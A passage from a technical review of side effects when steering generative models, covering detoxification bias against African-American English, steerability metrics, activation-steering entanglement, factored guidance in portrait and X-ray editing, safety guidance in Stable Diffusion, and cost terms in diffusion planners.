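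Perplexity was not reported for filtering, which does not change token probabilities, but filtering was included in a second test with crowdworkers. Each model continued 50 half-tweets in each dialect, and three crowdworkers compared every continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity. More than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic, and every method except retraining made the text less fluent. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English, where annotators preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as for the other prompts.

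Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities. A classifier trained on such labels therefore gives high toxicity scores to African-American English and to text that mentions minorities. Steering then makes both rarer, through the covariance effect described in the previous section. Off-manifold drift can't explain the part of the pattern that appears with filtering, because filtering is a form of best-of-n and only selects among the model's own samples.

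### Lower toxicity scores and lost coverage

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters: PPLM, filtering with up to four samples, and retraining from scratch on data without the more toxic documents. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored 25 continuations of each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

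| Method | Weights frozen? | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | Yes | 25% | 76% |
| Filtering | Yes | 5% | 31% |
| Retraining, strictest data filter | No | 17% | 41% |
| All three together | No | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average. But among the continuations that the classifier still scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than its scores suggested, and the disagreement grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest treatments, raters judged most of the flagged texts to be non-toxic. With the strictest retraining, 30.2% of the flagged texts contained the word "gay".

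Steering can make a toxicity classifier's flags less reliable simply by making toxic replies rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic replies and 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, about 91% of the flags are correct. If steering cuts the toxic share to 1.2%, only about a third of the flags are correct, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed. Further steering to reduce the number of flags would then mostly remove harmless text.

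Welbl and colleagues also measured coverage, the ability to model text about different groups and in different dialects, using loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The original model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but retraining raised it more for the female actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before retraining and the largest increase afterward. Retraining also harmed coverage of African-American English more than coverage of white-aligned English, which agrees with the findings of Xu and colleagues.

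These coverage results come from retrained models, so they are indirect evidence about steering. For filtering, the method that leaves the weights frozen, the loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 per token, with little difference between groups. That sounds reassuring, but Welbl and colleagues prove that loss would barely register even an extremely biased filter. If a filter accepts at least a share $\epsilon$ of outputs, the loss on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

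$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

per token. A filter could make 100-token texts about women a hundred times rarer, and their loss would rise by only 0.046. A large gap in loss is therefore evidence of bias, but a small one is weak evidence of fairness.

Ratings of text quality can miss the problem too. Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification changed the share of grammatical, comprehensible and consistent text by no more than 4%. Xu and colleagues found larger losses when they separated the prompts by dialect, so an average over all prompts can hide damage to a small group.

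The results of detoxification methods also vary from model to model. *UniDetox* (2025) compared methods on GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and found that the results of DExperts and two other methods varied more between models than those of its own method. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt gave limited detoxification on OPT-6.7B, failed on the other models tested, and made the text much less varied. The effects reported in 2021 may therefore differ in size on newer models. The risk from biased labels remains for any classifier trained on them.

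### Measuring text in several dimensions

The detoxification studies looked for side effects that researchers already suspected. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general measure. It scores every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Fixed formulas compute all four scores, so a faulty AI judge can't distort the results.

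When a user wants to move a source text from position $z_0$ to position $z^*$ and the model's rewrite lands at $\hat z$, the steering error is the distance from $\hat z$ to $z^*$. Chang and colleagues split this error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. Miscalibration is the first part divided by the length of the requested move, and it measures whether the rewrite moved too far or not far enough in that direction. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the second part divided by the length of the actual move.

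Suppose a user asks for a rewrite that is 0.3 harder to read than the original and equally formal, and the result is 0.2 harder and 0.2 more formal. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 = 0.33$. Orthogonality is $0.2/\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2} = 0.71$, the sine of the 45-degree angle between the requested change and the actual one. At this value, the unwanted change is as large as the wanted one.

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Every goal asked for changes in three of the four attributes, in words such as "make this slightly more formal". Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality in the Llama family, at 0.718. Miscalibration was lower in larger models, falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. But orthogonality hardly improved with size or release date, including in the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and o-series models, the newest from 2025.

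Not all of this error is a side effect. If a user asks for 0.3 more difficulty and 0.3 more formality and gets 0.3 and 0.1, orthogonality is 0.45, even though only the requested attributes changed. With three of the four attributes requested, much of the measured error may be this kind of imbalance between requested changes.

When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to change reading difficulty without mentioning formality, harder texts also tended to be more formal. The model's steering error was 0.535 for requests that went against this correlation, such as harder but less formal, and 0.404 for requests that followed it. The formulas that measure the two attributes don't force them to move together, because reading difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences, and formality on the mix of parts of speech.

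### Prompting, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Better prompts reduced errors in the size of the change more than errors in its direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt included specific instructions and omitted the request to leave everything else unchanged, but orthogonality stayed high.

Best-of-n worked better. With four samples, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median orthogonality of 0.673, lower than any larger model achieved with one sample. Each doubling of n after that lowered the steering error by at most 0.031. The score used for selection was the steering error, which penalises errors in all four measured attributes. The result shows that selection can reduce side effects that the score includes, but it takes many samples. It doesn't show what best-of-n does to attributes outside the score.

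The reinforcement learning experiment comes closer to answering that. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B using only difficulty and formality, requesting one at a time, and compared three rewards. The table gives averages over 1,024 test cases, and lower is better throughout.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
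| Original, best-of-128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the requested attribute only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on the other attribute only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on both | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.366 when the reward covered only the requested attribute. Including the other attribute in the reward lowered orthogonality to 0.160 and also improved the requested attribute. This comparison isolates the effect of leaving an attribute out of the objective, but it isn't a test of steering, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

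The original model's low orthogonality is partly misleading, because in 13.2% of cases the model copied the source text, which produces no side effects. Fine-tuning on both attributes eliminated the copying. The paper's text gives orthogonality after training as 0.121, but in its table that is the figure for best-of-128. The trained model's value is 0.160, slightly worse than the original's.

Chang and colleagues also report that training separated the two attributes. Average orthogonality went from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that followed the usual correlation, and from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests that opposed it. The gap closed mainly because the easier requests, those that followed the correlation, got worse.

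### A more favourable result

Shen, Xia and colleagues are more optimistic in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2026, first released in 2025). Much like Swiss-Knife, their method picks among several candidates for each step, using process reward models, which judge individual steps instead of finished answers. They report that this raised the chosen objective and left the other metrics "close to their original levels".

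The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and programming tutoring, and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about human values. The last column of the table gives Chang and colleagues' orthogonality, calculated from the average changes.

| Objective used for guidance | Change in that objective | Change in the other metrics | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 0.685 → 0.763 | Engagement 0.513 → 0.472 | 0.47 |
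| Mathematics: engagement | 0.513 → 0.719 | Accuracy 0.685 → 0.701 | 0.08 |
| Tutoring: accuracy | 0.640 → 0.713 | Engagement 0.338 → 0.266 | 0.70 |
| Tutoring: engagement | 0.338 → 0.466 | Accuracy 0.640 → 0.651 | 0.08 |
| Values: honesty | 0.304 → 0.469 | Truthfulness 0.190 → 0.338, helpfulness 0.575 → 0.645 | 0.70 |

The claim holds for guidance by engagement, which barely changed accuracy, but not for tutoring guided by accuracy, where engagement fell by a fifth, losing about as many points as accuracy gained. It also fails in the values test, where the other metrics rose far above their original levels. Guidance by honesty raised truthfulness slightly more than guidance by truthfulness did (0.338 against 0.330), as one would expect if the two scores are highly correlated.

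The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because they count different things. Chang and colleagues count any unrequested change in formality as a failure, whether the text becomes more or less formal. Shen and colleagues use metrics where higher is always better, so an unrequested increase counts as an improvement. Shen and colleagues also compare averages, in which opposite changes in individual replies cancel out, whereas Chang and colleagues measure each text. The orthogonality values in the table would probably be higher if they were calculated from individual replies.

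Their metrics are also few, and they trained a model to score each one. In the values test, reward models both guided the generation and produced the reported scores. The results show that selecting steps doesn't usually ruin two or three related qualities, but they can't show whether it changes length, tone or the treatment of minority groups.

### Activation steering

Some of the broadest tests for side effects concern a different technique. Activation steering adds a vector to a language model's internal activations while it generates text. In the most common version, a developer runs the model on examples with the wanted property and on examples without it, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector $v$. During generation, every affected activation $h$ becomes

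$$h + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

The weights stay frozen, as in the methods described so far, but no auxiliary objective scores the output. The strength $\lambda$ isn't a weight on a reward, and the method doesn't aim at a tilted distribution, so the earlier limits on exact tilts don't apply. In its basic form, the method keeps steering even when the text already has the wanted property.

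Activation steering results show how much else can change when developers adjust one behaviour of a frozen model, but not how often a weighted sum of rewards causes the same changes. Both approaches can change more than intended, because a steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of examples, wanted or not, and a classifier picks up whatever correlates with its labels.

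### Effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested five activation methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered on harmfulness, hallucination (invented or unsupported claims) or bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root-mean-square change over the set $D$ of datasets outside the target area:

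$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}.$$

Squaring the changes counts improvements as entanglement too. A moderate total can also hide a severe effect on a single dataset. If steering changes performance on one of 16 datasets by 40 percentage points and doesn't affect the others, entanglement is only 10 points.

Social behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a brand, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. Entanglement in the worst-affected area exceeded 10% for Llama and was around 5% for the other models, while entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% throughout. Reasoning may be more robust, but the tests also differ. The reasoning questions are multiple-choice, so a small change in the model's probabilities often leaves the answer the same. For social behaviours, GPT-4o judged free text, where a shift in tone is easier to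 see.

The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma choose more left-leaning opinions and Llama more right-leaning ones. Siu and colleagues also divided the gain on the target by the entanglement. This ratio exceeded 1 in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model for bias, but in only 2 for hallucination. Four of the five methods had a negative ratio for hallucination on Gemma. Entanglement can't be negative, so those methods must have made hallucination worse.

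The standard set-up rejected steering vectors that changed the model's predictions on neutral instructions too much, as measured by KL divergence. Removing this check often more than doubled entanglement. Applying the vector only to certain prompts reversed much of this increase, except when the target was bias.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether a vector changes only what it should, a quality they call specificity. They distinguish three kinds:

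- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours survive, such as refusing harmful requests when the goal is to stop refusing harmless ones.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

Of 12 earlier studies and benchmarks reviewed, eight checked general specificity and two checked control specificity, one only partly. None checked robust specificity.

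The first experiment steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Llama-3.2-3B, a difference-of-means vector raised the share of these requests that the model answered from 68% to 100%, while scores on general knowledge and school mathematics each rose by one point. The loss in general ability was statistically significant in only one of the 20 combinations of method and model. In standard tests, the models also mostly continued to refuse plainly harmful requests, but steering consistently weakened their resistance to misuse.

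In the second experiment, steering made models better at trusting a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models still answered correctly without a document, but they gave wrong answers more often when the document was irrelevant or misleading. One possible reason is that every document in the vector's training examples contained the right answer, so the examples did not distinguish relying on relevant information from relying on whatever is in the prompt.

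### Side effects that scores miss

An improved score doesn't show which outputs the vector suppressed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. In the models without fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but this difference wasn't visible in the overall scores. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning confines the activations to fewer directions, so a vector meant for one behaviour affects others as well. If so, a vector that works on a model without fine-tuning needs to be retested before use in a chatbot, because chatbots are fine-tuned.

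Reading a model's output can reveal more than checking the probability of one answer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search for differences in a model's text before and after a change. In one case, the changed model had begun to include promotional content and occasional hate speech, which scores based on a single answer token barely picked up. The cases include a model whose weights were edited to make it forget Harry Potter, so the results are evidence more about how to detect side effects than about steering.

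In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used difference-of-means vectors to steer the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each vector came from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, and $\lambda$ ranged from −5 to 5.

Unlike Siu and colleagues, they found little effect on the properties they weren't steering. The exception was a toxicity vector, which also made summaries more negative. A sentiment vector didn't noticeably change toxicity. With a small exact tilt, steering toxicity would change sentiment as much as steering sentiment at the same strength would change toxicity, because the covariance of two scores is the same in either order. But the toxicity vector worked only at strengths above about 2, where the text was already breaking down, so this result is poor evidence of how an exact tilt behaves.

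At strengths above 2 in either direction, the models began to invent facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that weren't in the article. None of the four properties describes this damage, and a sentiment classifier would rate the invented good news as a success. Sentiment vectors caused more invention than readability vectors, probably because simpler words can express the same facts, whereas a cheerful summary of bad news needs different facts. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the target.

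Larger models withstood strong vectors better, but vectors were also less necessary there, because prompts gave similar control with a negligible effect on quality. On Llama 1B, asking for an optimistic summary raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. A vector raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2.

Adding a matching prompt allowed the use of weaker steering vectors. Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 at a vector strength of 0.5 with the prompt, but needed a strength of about 1.5 without it. Braun and colleagues consider the combination the best compromise at moderate strengths, although at a given strength it damaged the text more than the vector alone.

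## Measured side effects in images and planned movements

Photo editing is a convenient test for side effects, because the original photograph shows what should have stayed the same. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, used this test on portraits and medical scans. Their portrait generator was trained on small photographs labelled as smiling or not, male or female, and young or old. To edit a photograph, they turned it into noise by running the sampler backwards, changed one or two labels, and generated the picture again with classifier-free guidance.

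The network receives all three labels together, so a single guidance strength amplifies all of them, including those the user did not change. To measure this, Xia and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each dataset and computed its AUROC on the edited images. For the label "smiling", AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random smiling face above a random unsmiling one, so guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. If AUROC rises for an unchanged label, the faces show that attribute more plainly than before.

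Factored guidance separates the labels into two groups. The network makes one prediction with only the changed labels, $\epsilon_{\text{ch}}$, one with only the unchanged labels, $\epsilon_{\text{un}}$, and one with no labels, $\epsilon_\varnothing$. The sampler then uses

$$\epsilon_\varnothing + \omega_{\text{ch}}\,(\epsilon_{\text{ch}} - \epsilon_\varnothing) + \omega_{\text{un}}\,(\epsilon_{\text{un}} - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

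with a separate strength for each group. This takes three network runs per step instead of two.

The table gives the AUROC of the third attribute when Xia and colleagues changed the other two. A strength of 1.0 means no extra guidance.

| Attributes changed | Attribute left alone | Global strength 1.0 | Global strength 2.5 | Separate strengths, 2.5 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and male | Young | 79.3% | 87.7% | 72.9% |
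| Smiling and young | Male | 94.6% | 99.8% | 85.5% |
| Male and young | Smiling | 82.5% | 98.5% | 80.0% |

Global guidance amplified the third attribute every time, by 5.2 to 16.0 points. Separate strengths removed the amplification and kept the intended edits about as strong. For example, when smiling and male were changed, their AUROCs were 98.9% and 99.0% with separate strengths, compared with 97.7% and 99.5% with global guidance.

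However, separate strengths overshot in all three cases, leaving the third attribute below its level at strength 1.0. For "male", the drop of 9.1 points was larger than the rise that global guidance had caused. A lower AUROC means the classifier had more trouble telling men from women, so some faces had probably become more androgynous or drifted towards the other sex. Xia and colleagues present this as successful suppression, and their comparison with other methods treats a lower off-target value as better even when it is negative.

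Correlation between attributes explains much of the overshoot. In the training photographs, the labels "male" and "young" have a correlation of −0.33, because the older people are more often men, while "smiling" is only weakly related to either. When Xia and colleagues changed one attribute at strengths of 2.5 and 1.0, changing "young" lowered the AUROC of "male" by 9.8 points, and changing "male" lowered that of "young" by 10.9. Drops involving "smiling" were only 3.2 to 4.3 points. Steering towards "old" also steers partly towards "male", and a strength of 1.0 on the "male" label is too weak to counter this. The paper gives two values for "young" at one of its settings, 76.2% and 71.1%, so differences of a few points are not very reliable.

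Raising the strength for the unchanged group corrects one attribute but shifts another. When the edit changed "male", "young" returned to its original level at a strength of about 2.0, but "smiling" was then 8.7 points too high. Giving every attribute its own strength would solve this, but would require one more network run per attribute at every step.

The guidance term scores all three labels, so the amplification is not strictly a side effect. At a strength of 2.5, the tilted distribution itself favours faces whose age, sex and expression are all more obvious. Some of the increase may even be an improvement. The classifier's AUROC for "young" rose from 79.3%, below the 82.8% measured on real photographs, to 87.7%. But Xia and colleagues also show a portrait in which guidance towards a smile added glasses, which is strictly a side effect because no label covers glasses.

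They also tested whether an edit could be undone by changing a smile and then changing it back. The average pixel error against the original photograph was 0.263 with global guidance at 3.0, 0.177 with separate strengths of 3.0 and 1.2, and 0.113 without extra guidance. Using separate strengths prevented a little over half of the error that global guidance added.

### Medical scans

The same effect could mislead doctors or the developers of diagnostic systems. Xia and colleagues trained a generator on chest X-rays labeled for sex, race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They then changed only the patient's sex.

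| Guidance | Effusion | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 75.6% |
| Global strength 3.0 | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Separate strengths, 3.0 and 1.2 | 89.4% | 74.5% |

On real X-rays, the classifiers reached 93.8% for effusion and 86.4% for race, so global guidance made both easier to recognise than in real patients. A developer might use such edits to check whether a diagnostic system treats men and women differently, but the edits would also change the signs of disease, which would spoil the comparison.

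The paper's main comparison understates the off-target change from global guidance. The paper defines off-target change as the average over all attributes meant to stay unchanged, but the 10.7 points it reports is the change in effusion alone. Including race raises the average to 14.0 points.

Some mammograms contain circular markers that staff place on the skin. When Xia and colleagues used global guidance to change the density of the breast tissue, it also added more circles to an example image, even though the markers are unrelated to the patient's body.

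### Safety guidance and ordinary prompts

Factored guidance needs a generator trained on separate labels. Stable Diffusion instead takes a free-form caption, which doesn't list everything a safety term should leave unchanged. Tests of safety guidance therefore rely on coarser measures, such as FID and user opinions.

Schramowski and colleagues tested all four presets of Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured unsafe content with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce it, and FID with 30,000 everyday captions. They also showed people pairs of steered and unsteered images generated from DrawBench, a general set of test prompts.

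| Preset | Images flagged as inappropriate | FID | Steered image rated at least as good in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39% | 14.43 | – |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% |

FID rose by 30% from the unsteered model to the maximum preset, yet Schramowski and colleagues claim no adverse effect on image quality. They argue that FID doesn't always match people's preferences, and they read the ratings as a slight preference for the steered images.

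The ratings don't establish that preference, because "at least as good" includes ties. Raters preferred the unsteered image in about 37% of judgements, so they preferred the steered image more often only if fewer than about 26% were ties. The paper's table doesn't separate ties from preferences for the steered image. The ratings do suggest that people noticed no difference between the weak and maximum presets on these prompts, even though FID differed by almost three points.

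The presets also change clothing and composition. For nude subjects, the medium preset tended to add a bikini, and the two stronger presets added more clothing, up to a dress. The method is meant to do this for sexual prompts, but the added clothing would be a side effect for a harmless request, such as a swimming lesson. The ratings above cover only overall quality and match with the prompt, so they don't measure this effect separately. The maximum preset has no warm-up period, so it can also change the image's layout. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that such strong settings conflict with their aim of keeping changes small.

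Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeGuider* that defences inside the generator distort the output even for harmless prompts, and give the example "There is a woman walking the sidewalk". They blame changes to the model's weights, but that can't explain any distortion from Safe Latent Diffusion, which they count among these defences, because it leaves the weights frozen. One example is also little evidence of how often the distortion occurs.

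### Who appears in the picture

Safety terms can change which people a generator depicts. The detectors behind them may flag some groups more than others, and the covariance effect would then make those groups rarer. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports one such difference for the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. Researchers generated an image from each of 4,614 captions whose original photographs had demographic labels. Captions of photographs of women produced a large share of the flagged images, while age, skin tone and ethnicity made no prominent difference.

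The experiment couldn't determine whether the generator produced more sexual images of women or the checker flagged images of women more readily. The checker is also a filter, not a steering term, so the result concerns steering only indirectly. If a developer steered with a similar detector, it would reduce sexualised images of women under the first explanation, but remove or cover women in harmless pictures under the second.

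The best demographic evidence on Safe Latent Diffusion comes from the test that combines a nationality with the word "body", which Schramowski and colleagues repeated with the strong preset. Nudity fell from over 75% to 12.0% for Japan and from 35% to 9.25% on average across the 50 countries, so Japan's rate went from more than twice the average to 1.3 times the average. Countries with more nudity before steering still tended to have more afterwards (rank correlation 0.52).

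That test measures how often the unwanted content appears for each nationality. It doesn't count how many women, older people or people with dark skin appear when the prompt is harmless, and neither do the paper's main quality tests. The published comparisons of later safety methods also rely mainly on FID, CLIP scores and safety detectors, so they don't show whether safety guidance changes the mix of people in ordinary pictures.

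Google's report on its image generator, *Imagen 3* (2024), uses classifiers to estimate the perceived age, gender and skin tone of people in images from generic prompts. It also counts the prompts whose images all show the same kind of person. A developer could run both tests on images generated from the same prompts with and without steering.

There is better reason to expect demographic changes from ordinary classifier-free guidance. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who found that guidance strength can change the demographic make-up of the people in the images, and that a correction that works at one strength may not work at another.

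The formula for the tilted distribution shows how much guidance could amplify a mild association. Suppose that men and women are equally common in a generator's output, and that an image of a man is 1.5 times as likely to fit the caption "a lawyer" as an image of a woman. At a guidance strength of 1, 60% of the lawyers are men. A strength of $\omega$ raises the ratio to the power $\omega$. At 7.5, a typical setting for Stable Diffusion, the ratio becomes $1.5^{7.5} \approx 21$, so 95% of the lawyers are men. Real samplers only approximate the tilted distribution, and other features of the image also matter.

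Measuring such changes takes many images. If a developer tests $K$ guidance strengths with $N$ images each, Rahman and colleagues show that every estimated share is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

of the true one, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. For five strengths, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this requires about 1,060 images per strength, or 5,300 for a single prompt. To reduce the cost, Rahman and colleagues train a small network to predict the demographic result at each strength without running the generator again. Their method still depends on a classifier that judges people's appearance, which may make its own mistakes about some groups.

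The opposite test is to steer the demographics and look for changes elsewhere. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) describes a method that instructs Stable Diffusion to vary the people it shows. Unsteered images of firefighters were strongly biased towards men, and the method produced women who were still recognisable as firefighters. The paper reports that the composition didn't change overall, but it bases this on example images, which are weak evidence of how often the background, clothing or pose changes.

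### What FID and CLIP scores miss

FID can miss a demographic change entirely. To compute it, a developer runs generated images and real photographs through a recognition network and summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its 2,048 features. FID is the distance between the two summaries:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $m$ is a mean, $C$ is a covariance, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

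Suppose one feature is 1 for images of women and 0 for images of men, and women appear in half of the real photographs. If steering reduces their share of the generated images from 50% to 30%, the feature's mean falls by 0.2 and its standard deviation by 0.04. Together these changes add about 0.04 to FID. A real network would spread the difference over many features, but the total could still be too small to notice in an FID of 20.

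FID can also fall when steering changes something, because it compares the steered images with real photographs, not with the images the generator would have made without steering. If only 30% of the real photographs showed women, the drop from 50% to 30% would improve FID. FID is even harder to interpret for edits, because a successful edit is supposed to change the image. Xia and colleagues make this point and treat their FID results as a supplement. At a strength of 3.0, FID was 21.2 to 22.2 with global guidance and 19.4 to 20.3 with separate strengths, but this difference doesn't show which attributes changed.

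The CLIP score has a different limitation, which is that it's largely insensitive to anything the caption leaves out. A caption about a lawyer fits both a young woman in a grey office and an old man in a library, so steering could replace the first with the second in every image without changing the score much. The results of Modular Energy Steering on Stable Diffusion 3 may be an example of this insensitivity.

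Both measures also average over all prompts, which can hide serious damage to a few harmless images. A more informative evaluation would compare steered and unsteered images that start from the same noise, and report separately on the images where the term intervened.

### Guides and judges that resemble each other

An evaluation can also be too favourable because the judge makes the same mistakes as the guide. Suppose that the guide's score is $q + e$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e$ is an error, and that the judge's score is $q + e'$. All three quantities are normally distributed with the same variance, quality is independent of both errors, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If selection raises the guide's score by $L$ on average, then

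$$\text{true gain} = \frac{L}{2}, \qquad \text{gain according to the judge} = \frac{(1+\rho)L}{2}.$$

The judge measures the gain correctly if its errors are independent of the guide's. If the guide and the judge are the same model, the measured gain is twice the real one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, as might be true of two versions of CLIP trained on similar data, the measured gain is 60% too high.

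This weakness affects Na and colleagues' first nudity results and, to a lesser extent, Tan and colleagues' celebrity tests, which relied on two versions of CLIP. A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's, and a different architecture may not be enough if both models were trained on the same images or labels.

The same problem applies to side effects. If neither the guide model nor the judge model responds to distorted hands, the guidance won't steer images away from them and the judge's score won't reflect them. People can catch such errors, but only if the questions they answer cover the affected part of the image.

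### Searching over the starting noise

A diffusion model's output depends on the noise it starts from, so a developer can get a higher-scoring output by trying different starting noise. The simplest method is best-of-n, which generates n images and keeps the one that a scoring model, called a verifier, rates highest.

Ma and colleagues found in 2025 that when this kind of search raises the score from one verifier, it can lower the score from another. A verifier for visual appeal, for instance, doesn't measure whether an image follows the prompt. If scores for visual appeal and prompt match are normally distributed and have a correlation of −0.2 among unsteered images, best-of-16 raises visual appeal by 1.77 standard deviations and lowers prompt match by 0.35.

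Best-of-n rules out off-manifold drift, so a developer can predict such a loss before deployment by scoring a few hundred unsteered images per prompt with both verifiers.

Combining several verifiers protects the qualities they measure but reduces the gain in each, because selecting among 16 images provides only a limited improvement, which is divided among the verifiers. Properties that no verifier measures, such as variety, can still decline. If the verifier always scores a centred subject on a plain background higher, a user who requests four pictures may get four similar ones, each of which looks fine by itself.

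### Cost terms for planned movements

Planned movements are easier to check than pictures, because a program can calculate whether a path runs through a wall or takes a car off the road. They also have stricter requirements, since a robot that hits something at one of 200 time steps has failed, while a picture with one odd corner may still be usable.

Most guided planners build on Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Diffuser as a method that trains a diffusion model on recorded trajectories of states and actions. A developer then steers generation with the gradient of a task objective, such as reaching a goal. The model generates the whole trajectory at once, so a requirement on the last step can influence the first.

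Let $s_1, \dots, s_T$ be the positions in a plan, $g$ the goal, and $d(s)$ the distance from $s$ to the nearest obstacle. Typical cost terms are

$$\underbrace{\sum_t \max\big(0,\, d_{\text{safe}} - d(s_t)\big)^2}_{\text{collision}}, \qquad \underbrace{\lVert s_T - g\rVert^2}_{\text{goal}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_t \lVert s_{t+1} - s_t\rVert^2}_{\text{smoothness}}.$$

The collision cost is zero when every point is at least $d_{\text{safe}}$ from an obstacle. Closer points get a push directly away from it.

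Each term can worsen something it doesn't measure. If a car passes a parked van with a gap of 0.6 metres and the collision term penalises gaps under 1 metre, the gradient pushes the car sideways by up to 0.4 metres, even if that takes it over the centre line. If the obstacle is ahead, the push points backwards and the car slows down or stops. A stationary car has few collisions, so a planner judged only on collisions can look safer as it becomes less useful.

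The smoothness term reduces progress in a way that is easy to calculate. Take a straight trip of 10 metres in ten equal steps, and let the plan cover a distance of $L$. The smoothness cost is $L^2/10$. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the goal cost $(10-L)^2$, the lowest total is at

$$L = \frac{10\lambda}{0.1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the plan stops 0.9 metres short, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it covers only half the distance. The base distribution would make such plans less likely if the training trips all reached their goals, but the terms themselves never favour arriving.

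Zhong and colleagues applied guided diffusion to traffic simulation in 2022. Developers of self-driving cars need simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic but also produces the situations they choose. Zhong and colleagues wrote rules, such as a speed limit or a ban on collisions, in a formal language for statements about time. They converted each rule into a differentiable score and used the score's gradient to guide sampling.

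They evaluated realism separately from rule compliance by comparing accelerations and jolts with those in recorded driving. They also counted collisions and departures from the road. The separation matters because simulated cars can follow a rule in ways no driver would, such as braking hard whenever another car comes near. Even a collision term that works perfectly makes traffic less realistic in one respect, because real drivers do pass too close and sometimes crash. A simulator without these events would be an easier test for a self-driving system than real roads are.

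Collision terms can also sharply reduce task success, as they did under plain guidance in Yu and colleagues' cube-stacking tests.

### Plans that run through walls

Averaging can make a plan impossible even without a collision term. Recordings of long journeys are expensive to collect, so some planners generate short overlapping segments and average the generator's predictions where they overlap. Lee and colleagues explain how this fails when there are two ways around an obstacle. If one segment goes left and the next goes right, each is realistic, but the average of their predictions leads straight into the obstacle.

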